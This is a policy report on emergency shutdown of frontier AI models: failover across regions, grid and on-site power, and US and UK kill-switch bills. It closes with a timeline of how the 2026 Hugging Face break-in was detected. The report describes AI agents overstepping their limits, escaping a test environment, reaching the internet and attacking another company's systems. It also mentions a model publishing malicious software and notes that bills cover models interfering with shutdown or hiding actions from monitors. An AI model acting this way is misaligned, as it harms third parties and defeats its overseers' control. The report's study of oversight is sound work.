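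A model's weights remain in storage after the machines stop. Deleting them would make the shutdown harder to reverse and could destroy evidence, so Lieu's bill would require the company to preserve them. The model then stays off only as long as no one with access to a stored copy runs it.

Nobody can reliably recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively simple, technically, to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres. They don't know whether anyone could shut down a system that has spread widely across personal computers, and say that even finding the machines might be impossible. As last resorts, they suggest researching measures such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics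 over a wide area. Either would do enormous harm to people who had nothing to do with the model.

Most home computers couldn't run a frontier model today, but many companies and universities have enough hardware. Barnett and colleagues mention designing models that can run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights less useful, but no working prototype exists yet.

### A model served from three regions

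Suppose an American developer serves a model from Virginia, Texas and Norway, with 500 copies in each place. Each copy needs 32 chips. On an ordinary day the copies are 60% busy, so 900 copies running at full capacity could meet demand. The US government then learns that the model is dangerous and orders a stop.

If only the Virginia site obeys, failover sends its requests to Texas and Norway. Those sites have 1,000 copies between them, so they can do all the work and users may not notice any difference. If Virginia and Texas both stop but Norway doesn't, the Norwegian copies can run at full capacity and do

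500 ÷ 900 ≈ 56%

of the original work. The government would have stopped two of the three sites but less than half of the work.

The quickest way to stop a model would be for its developer to withdraw it everywhere. The developer could block requests as they enter its network, then shut down the copies in each region. The government would then need a list of sites mainly to check that this had been done. But if the developer refused to act, or had lost control of its own systems, officials would have to contact each site separately.

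| What the authority must know | What remains if this entry is missing |
|---|---|
| The model version, and any versions adapted from it | Adapted versions, possibly under other names |
| Operators and emergency contacts in Virginia and Texas | Up to 500 copies at each site |
| Operator, emergency contact and responsible authority in Norway | 500 copies, doing up to 56% of the original work |
| Who controls failover and automatic restarts | Work that moves to another site, or new copies that replace the stopped ones |
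| Other companies that host the model | Copies serving those companies' customers |
| Copies that the developer's staff use | Internal work, even after the public service closes |
| Backup and on-site power at each location | After a power cut, whatever the generators can support |
| Where the weights are stored and who can load them | Nothing at first, but someone could restart the model |

When a cloud company serves a developer's model on its own chips, the developer may be unable to switch those copies off, even if it wants to comply with an order to do so.

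The site in Norway is the hardest for the US government to shut down without the developer's help. Unless an American company runs it, the US government has to ask the Norwegian authorities to act, and they may want evidence before they shut down a business on their territory.

### Electricity as a lever

Utilities can already cut power to data centres in some emergencies. Utility Dive reports that a Texas law lets them disconnect sites of 75 MW or more when a shortage forces them to cut off customers. The rule covers sites that have joined the state's main grid since January 2026, which must install shutoff equipment to connect.

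Some sites must also disconnect from the grid at short notice in an emergency. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes a planned 260 MW AI data centre that will share a grid connection with a wind farm. In July, the Texas utility commission decided that the data centre must disconnect within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. Crusoe, one of the companies behind the project, argued that such fast shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that companies accept in return for a faster connection. Half an hour should normally be enough to save a checkpoint, so for training, the argument about damaged hardware seems stronger than the one about lost data.

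However, these rules exist to protect the grid, and a data centre can leave the grid without stopping work. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. During a heatwave in July, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) let PJM direct data centres and other large users to run their backup generators. The aim was to leave more grid electricity for everyone else and avoid blackouts. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports on a similar order in October.

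PJM came close to using this power on the evening of 2 July. It warned large users that they might have to be ready to switch to backup within 15 minutes, but never gave the instruction, according to ReliabilityFirst (2026), which oversees grid reliability in the region.

Three weeks later, on 22 July, a power line in northern Virginia failed, and data centres responded to the disturbance by disconnecting from the grid. PJM reports that about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup generation without warning. Much of the computing presumably carried on, even though the drop in demand looked like a mass shutdown on the grid's meters.

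The sudden drop in demand also disturbed the grid's voltage and frequency, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within the required limits. An authority that wanted to cut off several gigawatt-sized sites at once would therefore have to warn the grid operator or reduce their power in stages.

Backup generators run only while they have fuel, and the largest AI sites increasingly have too few to run at full capacity. On-site power plants do much more to reduce the effect of disconnecting a site from the grid. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes several ways to supply a data centre that needs 1,000 MW. If the site's plant can run separately from the grid, disconnecting the site would leave the following power available.

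| Power supply | What could keep running |
|---|---|
| Grid, with backup generators | Whatever the backup can support, until the fuel runs out |
| 250 MW on-site plant, with the grid supplying the rest | About 250 MW, plus whatever any backup can support |
| 1,200 MW on-site plant, with a smaller grid connection | All 1,000 MW |
| On-site plant only | All 1,000 MW |

Most data centres still depend on the grid. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American data-centre computing by the end of 2026. For comparison, the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide have 15.7 GW.

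The share will probably grow, although estimates of how much differ widely. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that data centres worldwide had 2 GW of on-site gas power running in March and about 114 GW planned. Michael Thomas, who runs the research company Cleanview, found 59 American data centres with plans to generate their own power. Together they have about 90 GW of announced capacity, more than a quarter of all planned data-centre capacity in the country.

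Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) gives an even higher estimate of 189 GW of planned on-site gas power in the United States. The researcher who made the estimate says it is nearly impossible to tell which proposals are realistic. Holbrook and colleagues count only binding equipment orders and still reach 75 GW, so the trend doesn't depend on speculative announcements.

OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which was about to open in September 2026, is an extreme case. It has 1.4 GW of IT capacity, more than 500 gas engines and no grid connection, so no electricity utility can switch it off. An authority would have to contact whoever runs the engines or supplies the gas, so its emergency contact list should include both.

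Even where a site uses the grid, it may be unclear which officials can set the rules for cutting it off. In October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected most of a PJM plan for reducing power to large users that had no matching new generation. The commission said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

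### Hospitals, banks and public services

A hospital might depend on a data centre that an authority wants to stop, or on the dangerous model running there. If the hospital only keeps its patient records in the building, the operator can protect it by shutting down the AI cluster and leaving the other machines running. If its doctors use the model, shutting down only the cluster would still cut them off, and the hospital would need a replacement.

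Lieu's bill suggests moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would probably need the fewest changes to a hospital's software, but it could have the fault that prompted the stop. A model from another company would be less likely to share the fault, though the hospital would have to test the model in advance. For some tasks, the best backup may be staff who still know how to do the work themselves.

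The bill would also have officials consider the danger to critical infrastructure and, where practicable, companies would have to tell users how an order affected them. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes concerns about whether businesses could keep operating through a forced shutdown.

To protect essential services, an authority must know which ones depend on a site or model. Onwurah says the British government doesn't track its reliance on Amazon and Microsoft. If so, the government would struggle to predict which public services would fail if one of the companies' sites stopped.

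The Department of Energy's order on backup power exempts generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals, emergency call centres and water-treatment plants. This is a useful precedent, but the order doesn't specify whether a commercial data centre that runs a hospital's software would qualify for the exemption. An emergency list for AI would have to include such indirect connections.

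### Controls, drills and restart

Lieu's bill would put duties on companies that offer powerful models to others. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed duties for data centre operators in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Eleven other MPs backed it, but the government had not endorsed it when Computer Weekly published *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

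| Preparation | Lieu's bill | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Installed controls | Ability to stop the model, close access and suspend accounts | Equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order |
| Secure channel for orders | Not mentioned | Required |
| Regular drills | Not mentioned | Required |
| Proof of compliance | Company confirms, then officials verify | Not mentioned |
| Conditions for restart | Not mentioned | Incident report and steps to prevent a recurrence |

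A good law would need all five. The controls are probably the easiest part, since Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to restricting AI work at the level of a data centre. They consider controls built into chips much less mature.

Proving that a model has stopped is harder. In the three-region example, the 500 copies in Texas use 16,000 chips. At about 1.42 kilowatts for each H100 and its supporting hardware, they draw roughly 23 MW, so a power meter could help confirm that most of them had stopped. A single remaining copy would draw only about 45 kilowatts, which at a 200 MW site is about 0.02% of the load, too little to notice among ordinary variations. To confirm that every copy had stopped, officials would need the operator's job records or would have to check in person that the machines were off. Lieu's bill allows for both.

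Drills would test the controls as well as the contact list. A developer could stop a test model in one region, see where its requests went, and time each step from the official's call to the final confirmation. A drill that stopped a whole site would be much more expensive. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that serving models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $11 million an hour.

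Neither legislative proposal cites a test in which a company shut down a frontier model at all its sites, and Barnett and colleagues don't describe one either. There may be no public record of such a test. Data centre staff get practice from power failures, but their aim then is to keep the computers running. Staff who are very good at that may never have tried to make sure a model stays off.

With so much revenue at stake, a company would probably press for an early restart. Sobel's amendment would require it to report the incident and fix the cause before restarting. It would be sensible to decide in advance which official can approve a restart and what evidence that person needs. The developer could then restore the model in one region and monitor it there before restoring it in others.

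### Attacks on the controls

A remote shutdown control could become a target for attackers, who could then switch off a model that hospitals were using or halt a competitor's training run. The danger would be greatest if a government had one control that worked at every site, because a single break-in could stop them all.

But a government doesn't need a control like that, because developers and cloud companies can already manage their machines remotely. An official could send a verified instruction to a company's staff, who would confirm it with a second official before acting. This would take longer and depend on the company's cooperation. Each site could also have a manual switch that works without a network, in case the company refused or had lost control.

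These precautions reduce the risk without removing it. If the weights were intact, a company could usually recover from a false stop within hours or days, but that could be too long for a hospital without a backup. The controls also need protection from the model. Lieu's bill lists interference with a shutdown among the incidents it covers, which is a good reason to keep the controls on systems the model can't reach.

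### What one country can achieve

Another objection is that a stop in one country achieves little if the same model runs abroad or foreign competitors carry on. How serious this is depends on the country and what it wants to stop. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government might have a company to contact for about 76% of the world's computing, so it could interrupt a great deal of frontier work. Britain has far less computing and couldn't halt AI development, but it might be able to stop a cyberattack run from a British site. Computer Weekly reports that Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group Control AI, makes a similar case for Sobel's amendment, arguing that Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it can't disconnect a threat on its own soil.

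The objection is much stronger against a national plan for a lasting halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an international "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt frontier AI when the world decides to. It argues that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control have reason to support building this capacity, because governments could use it to respond to other national security threats.

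An international halt would still depend on each country's preparations, since someone there would have to find the sites, give the orders and check that they were followed. Countries that had practised this could also show one another how they would prove that their sites had stopped.

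## Legal powers to order a stop

A company that can switch off a model within minutes may have no legal duty to do so when a government asks. To compel it, an official needs the power to issue a stop order, a binding instruction to interrupt the work. The company may also be unable to obey unless another rule has already required it to install and test the controls. A law can include either the power to order a stop or the duty to prepare for one without including the other.

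### Having the power and being ready

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but it would not have given any agency an emergency power to order them to do so. The decision would mostly have stayed with the company, which would have lost revenue for as long as the model was off.

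Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. But the Act doesn't explicitly require developers of such models to build shutdown controls in advance. The Commission's power applies to models on the European market, so it is better suited to stopping a public service than a training run.

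### Two American bills

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, members of Congress introduced two bills with emergency stop powers: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the AI Kill Switch Act from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran.

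Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The July text would have prevented states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects, but the revised bill would not override stronger state laws, according to the newsletter Transformer. The revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models. The table compares the emergency provisions of the two bills as originally introduced.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
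|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk, even before any incident | An incident that has already happened |
| Training | Covered | Not covered |
| Internal use | Covered | Unclear, and only if the company also offers models to others |
| Duration | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | No limit given |
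| Appeal | Hearing before an officer the Secretary chooses; no court can block the first order | To the Secretary within 48 hours, with a decision in five days; the order stays in force |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day |
| Duty to be able to stop | Not explicit | Yes, with penalties of up to $2 million a day |
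| Checking of compliance | None | Officials verify that the company has obeyed |

Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The bill takes this definition almost word for word from California's SB 53, which uses it to decide what developers must disclose. The definition is less suitable for deciding when to stop a model. For example, if a criminal closely supervised a model during a cyberattack, the company's lawyers could argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight.

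The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold. TechRepublic reports that it includes any loss of control, as well as unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Interfering with a shutdown or hiding actions from a monitor would also count, even if nobody was harmed.

Suppose testers discover that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody has tried it yet. The Secretary of Commerce might be able to act under the FRONTIER Act if the danger was close enough, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. If a model instead hid its actions from its monitors without hurting anyone, Homeland Security could act immediately, while Commerce would first need evidence that mass harm was imminent.

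The Kill Switch Act might not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, which its sponsors cite in support of it. The Act's definition excludes events that occur in structured testing. OpenAI's model was in a test when it escaped, but the break-in happened on another company's computers. The sponsors presumably want to cover such cases, and adding a sentence that says so would prevent a dispute during an incident.

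The Kill Switch Act also applies only to companies that offer a covered model to others and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. A start-up that had trained a very capable model but sold nothing would be exempt. The model must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current market prices. At the prices Egan and Heim used in 2023, $100 million buys about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. As computing gets cheaper, an existing model could fall below the threshold without becoming less dangerous, although officials would update the definitions every year.

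The daily fines may not be enough to stop a big company. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of serving brings in $10 million in less than an hour and $20 million in less than two. Fines under the FRONTIER Act could add up if officials counted several violations at once, but the threat of prison would probably influence executives more. The smaller fine for having no shutdown controls may work better than either, because it comes to as much as $730 million a year, probably far more than the controls would cost.

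The July text of the FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way to suspend a frontier developer's work because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it. The Kill Switch Act doesn't, so Congress would have to amend the bills before passing both.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would spare officials from having to gather evidence and issue an order while millions of people were already using the model. But harmless advanced models would have to wait too, and approval at release would come too late to stop a dangerous training run or prevent staff from using the model internally.

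The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would have to supervise training and research as well as finished products. The draft would place evaluators inside companies, who could help with this. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so it would provide little help in an emergency before then.

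None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026. But the US government had already shown in June that it could force a developer to withdraw a model without them.

### The order to Anthropic

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By Anthropic's account, the letter ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

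The government had asked for one of the narrowest kinds of interruption, a ban on certain users, but this led to a worldwide shutdown of two models. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, Americans could have kept their access. But making every chatbot user prove their nationality would seriously intrude on their privacy, so it isn't obvious that companies should prepare for this kind of order.

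The government didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover some technical information as well as physical goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

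Whether the rules stretch that far depends on what the government was controlling. There are three possibilities.

| What the government might control | How well export law fits | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Best, because the weights are the technology itself | Mainly foreign employees, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Arguable, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreigners, but only for those answers |
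| Any use of the running model | Weakest, because remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export | All foreign users |

Anthropic's description of the letter matches the last row. The government's position is harder to defend because the Remote Access Security Act was meant to close this gap. The government could still argue that only a complete ban would keep dangerous answers from foreigners, but that argument would depend on Anthropic's safeguards being inadequate.

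The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, was for Fable 5. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor security flaws. It said the government had known about these flaws before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

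Outsiders couldn't settle this without seeing the test. The choice of target was easier to criticise. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and it was already in a court dispute with Anthropic, which it had tried to label a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to stop working with Anthropic. None of this proves that the order was a punishment. The government could have disliked the company and still been right about its model, but it had published no standard that outsiders could use to check.

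Both sides signalled that they wanted to settle the matter quickly. It is unclear what happened to the June order, but Anthropic stayed in the market. In November the company introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as successors to the two models, and Fable 5.2 is available to the public.

### Britain's last-resort power

British ministers have had fewer legal powers. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question from that January about what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if the AI Security Institute found a serious risk that the model would help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, replied that the government preferred to regulate AI at the point of use, through the laws for each sector. Under this approach a regulator can keep a faulty medical tool out of hospitals, but it can do much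 less about someone using a chatbot to develop a weapon at home.

Alex Sobel's new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have filled part of this gap. The text published by UK Parliament would let ministers make regulations that give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

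- something had compromised important computer systems;
- an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused or contributed to this;
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life.

The definition of "used or deployed" covers only systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, but the duties to install shutdown equipment and hold drills would also apply to data centres that train AI. A site that trained a model for its developer's staff would therefore have to be ready for a shutdown, but the Secretary of State might have no power to order one if that model escaped and attacked a hospital.

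The safeguards are better than those in the American bills. Within seven days of an order, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament a report with the reasons and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If officials closed a building or switched off systems themselves to enforce the rules, the company could apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and award compensation. The clause doesn't expressly provide for such an application against the original order, though a company could presumably seek judicial review. Computer Weekly reports that the clause's supporters came from several parties and included George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister.

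The clause evidently didn't get into the bill, because members of the House of Lords were still calling for emergency shutdown powers in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government didn't commit itself either way that month. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to a committee of MPs that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

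On 12 October the government promised to consider strengthening the bill against loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight, and to consider the reporting of near misses. Narayan advised developers who couldn't control a system's risks "do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This was a request, since the government had announced no power to prevent a release.

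The amendment that followed a week later didn't clearly provide a power to order a stop. Even if it gives ministers the wide powers of inspection and testing that Smith describes, these would mainly help them find out whether a model is dangerous. A fine might persuade the developer to withdraw the model, but it wouldn't legally require the developer to switch it off immediately.

The bill does contain a general power for the Secretary of State to direct regulated organisations in the interests of national security. Ministers might try to use it to make a data centre disconnect a dangerous model. The operator's lawyers could object that MPs had seen a proposal for an explicit shutdown power and had not added it to the bill. It would be better to settle this legal question before an emergency.

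In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment among its ten gaps. It listed weak controls on training and internal deployment as a separate gap, so a power to halt deployment would not necessarily fix them. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. The Fable 5 dispute was such a disagreement, and had it happened in Britain, the company could have carried on.

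On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. This was the first of four principles he wants to discuss with other countries as Britain takes over the G20 presidency, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham called them the start of a conversation, and they create no legal power. As of early December, Britain had no explicit power to order a frontier model to stop, its data centres had no duty to be ready for such an order, and the bill was not yet law.

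### Speed and fair procedure

The case for an emergency power is strongest when a model is already doing harm. If officials had to prove their case before acting, they would often be too late, because a cyberattack can spread in minutes and a court hearing takes days to arrange. The Cabinet Office expects a major incident involving AI agents to develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

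But a mistaken order would be expensive. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that stopping a gigawatt of serving for the full 45 days of a first FRONTIER order would cost about $12 billion in lost revenue. No court could intervene in that time. The appeal under the Kill Switch Act is faster, but the Secretary who gave the order would decide it. A company that used its full 48 hours and waited five days for a decision would lose about $2 billion.

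A better arrangement would let an official stop a model immediately and require an independent judge to review the evidence within a few days. The judge could hear secret evidence in private. If the judge found the order unjustified, the model could be back in service within the week, and the government would have a reason to be more careful about issuing another.

Training usually leaves more time for fair procedure, since giving the developer two days to respond would take only 7% of a 29-day run. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary of Commerce must normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a first order, but can skip that step if the danger is too imminent.

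### Could a government misuse the power?

The power to order a stop gives a government unusually strong leverage over a company, because a few weeks offline could permanently lose it customers to competitors. The threat alone might be enough to make a developer change its political views, accept a military contract or drop a lawsuit.

Only days before the June letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that posed unacceptable risks. He wanted the decision to take account of a third-party assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrariness. Rozenshtein similarly concludes from the June dispute that Congress should set proper standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch models on and off.

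The June order shows that a determined government can already find a power to use, and a power written for exports has few safeguards designed for AI. This is a good answer to people who oppose any new law because a government might abuse it. The FRONTIER Act would at least require a written order stating the factual basis, the corrective steps the developer could take and the conditions for lifting the order. A court or a journalist could compare those reasons with how officials had treated other companies.

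A new law wouldn't necessarily replace the old powers. The July text made the FRONTIER procedure exclusive only for imminent catastrophic risk, so a future administration could call its concern "national security" instead and send another export letter. The law's safeguards can work only if Congress closes that route or attaches similar safeguards to it.

### Investment and access to models

A company might hesitate to build or release a model in a country where officials could switch it off. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a frontier model could weaken confidence in the American AI industry, and that restrictions on foreign employees could drive away researchers the industry needs. Customers would also have to keep a backup model ready.

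For Britain, the risk is mostly that it could lose access to foreign models, including those its companies need to defend themselves. Smith points out, for example, that in October researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a security flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. If defenders lost access to such a model during a cyberattack, they could be worse off than the attackers, who might be using a different one.

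These drawbacks depend heavily on how often officials use the power and how well companies can predict when they will. Clause 12 would apply only in a catastrophe, so a developer planning a product launch would have little reason to fear it. A power to block any model that "poses a risk" would worry developers much more. Investors in American companies already have to allow for a stop, since Anthropic lost two products in one evening without any new law.

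### Models run from other countries

Much of the AI that British people use runs on computers abroad. If a model running in Virginia attacked a British hospital, closing every data centre in London wouldn't stop it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's legal reach. A power to restrict access, like the one ministers were exploring in September, would suit this case better than a shutdown power, because British network companies could block connections to the model. Determined users and attackers could probably get around the block.

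An American order can have much wider effects. The letter to Anthropic cut British users off from two models without any decision by the British government. In the June debate in the UK Parliament, the MP Chi Onwurah cited this as an example of how a foreign decision could disrupt public services that rely on American technology. Peers' proposals for a British kill switch wouldn't help with that problem, which is why the headline of Kelly's article calls the switch half a solution.

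Neither country can use these powers to recall a model with public weights, and the committee expects cheap Chinese models of this kind to become widespread in the British economy. Officials could still order a British data centre to stop running such a model if they knew it was there.

### Which facilities would the order have to reach?

Most of these powers rely on the developer to carry out the order, so a list of data centre sites matters most if the developer refuses or has lost control of the model.

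| Power | Who receives the order | What it would tell officials about the sites |
|---|---|---|
| Export letter of June 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, affiliates and anyone else taking part in the work | The order names models and the developer, not sites |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Company offering the model | Some sites, when officials check compliance |
| MONITOR Act | Developer seeking approval | The model and its developer, but not necessarily its sites |
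| SAFE AI Act | Developer | Whatever the evaluators inside the company find out |
| UK new clause 12 | Probably the data centre operator | Which sites have shutdown controls, but not necessarily which models they run |

If Anthropic had refused to comply in June, the government could have turned to Amazon, which owns the chips at the New Carlisle site. But Anthropic also uses SpaceXAI's chips in Memphis, and it could have kept the models running at any site that officials had missed. Officials would therefore have needed a list of every company that hosted the models.

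The FRONTIER Act would make it lawful to pursue those companies, because its orders would bind everyone who takes part in the forbidden work. But its criminal penalties would apply only to people who have actual notice of the order. A cloud company unaware of the order could keep running the model without committing a crime, and officials can't notify a company they don't know about.

Clause 12 acts on data centres directly, so it depends even more on knowing the sites. Suppose investigators trace an attack to a model on rented chips somewhere in Britain. Ofcom's planned register wouldn't name the tenants, so officials would have to ring one operator after another. If they found the building but not the customer responsible, they might order the whole building to close, which could also take a hospital's records offline.

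The clause already provides for regular emergency exercises, which are a partial remedy. The regulations could require each operator to show during these exercises that it can identify its large AI customers and disconnect one without affecting the others.

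## How oversight becomes late or blind

An authority with the legal power to stop a dangerous model still has to find out about it in time. Oversight is late if the authority learns a necessary fact too late to act on it, and blind if the authority never learns it. The missing fact may be that a danger exists, which model is causing it, where the model is running or who can switch it off. An authority may know some of these but not others. Information that stays in a regulator's files and never reaches the emergency team doesn't count as known.

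### The timing condition

A stop prevents the harm only if four steps fit into the time available:

learning of the danger + deciding what to do + finding every relevant facility + carrying out the stop < time until the harm becomes irreversible.

Response time runs from when the danger begins, which may be long before anyone notices it. Finding a facility includes reaching someone who can act there. This step isn't complete until officials have found every site, because failover can move the work to one they missed.

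Suppose a model starts an attack whose harm becomes irreversible after 48 hours. The figures below are invented to show how much depends on each step.

| Step (hours) | Contact list ready | No list | List ready, but the company reports after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the danger | 12 | 12 | 360 |
| Deciding | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Finding every facility | 1 | 72 | 1 |
| Stopping | 3 | 3 | 3 |
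| Total | 22 | 93 | 370 |
| In time? | Yes | No | No |

With the list, officials finish 26 hours early. Without it they are 45 hours late, and searching for sites while ministers decide would save them only six of those hours. In the last column, the list makes no difference because the harm has already been irreversible for 13 days when officials first hear of it. Here the list can help officials finish in time only if they learn of the danger within 38 hours.

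Many harms have no single deadline. An attack on a company's computers may spread for days, so stopping it halfway through still prevents some of the damage. But if a model's weights have been stolen, switching off the original machines doesn't recover the copy.

### Reporting periods and fast harms

A 29-day training run that starts on a random day of a 91-day quarter has about a two in three chance, (91 − 29) ÷ 91, of beginning and ending between two quarterly reports. Reporting planned runs in advance solves most of this problem. Advance notice is especially useful because, as Belfield points out, people often discover what a model can do only after training or even release. An authority that knew when a run would end could at least have testers ready.

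Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill gives operators seven days to report changes to their details. This limit affects how quickly officials can find a site, not when they learn of a danger. The delay would do little damage, even in an emergency. If every operator changed its emergency number once a year and took the full week to report it, about 2% of the numbers would be wrong at any time. If an order had to reach five operators, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one number was out of date.

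GCHQ might not learn of a new digital or managed service provider until about 15 months after it starts operating. The bill as introduced, published by UK Parliament, would give a new provider three months to register with the Information Commission and require the Commission to send GCHQ its registers once a year. If a provider used the full three months and just missed one annual copy, GCHQ would not receive its name until the next one, unless someone passed it on sooner.

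The AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day limit is more serious, because it delays the first step. The 15 days also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. Some harms are over long before that. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a malicious software package that a Claude model published to a public software registry during a test. The package was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems automatically removed it, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it. Officials could not have acted that quickly, even if the company had been required to report within 24 hours.

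### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were working as agents, meaning they pursued tasks by themselves over many steps. Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
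| Around 26 May | Agents gained forbidden internet access during training | A team at OpenAI noticed some of it |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a cyber test; they advised that it need not stop | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, shut the service down, and then resumed cyber tests | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Apparently nobody |
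| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face detected an attack but not its source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public and law enforcement, but still not the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data | Neither company knew of the connection |
| 19 July | An alert revealed agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI, which didn't yet connect it with Hugging Face |
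| 20 July | The companies realised that they were investigating the same attack | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI reported all work with this family of models shut down, then stopped all training and serving of the main model | OpenAI |
| 29 July | OpenAI found another version still in use and shut it down | OpenAI |

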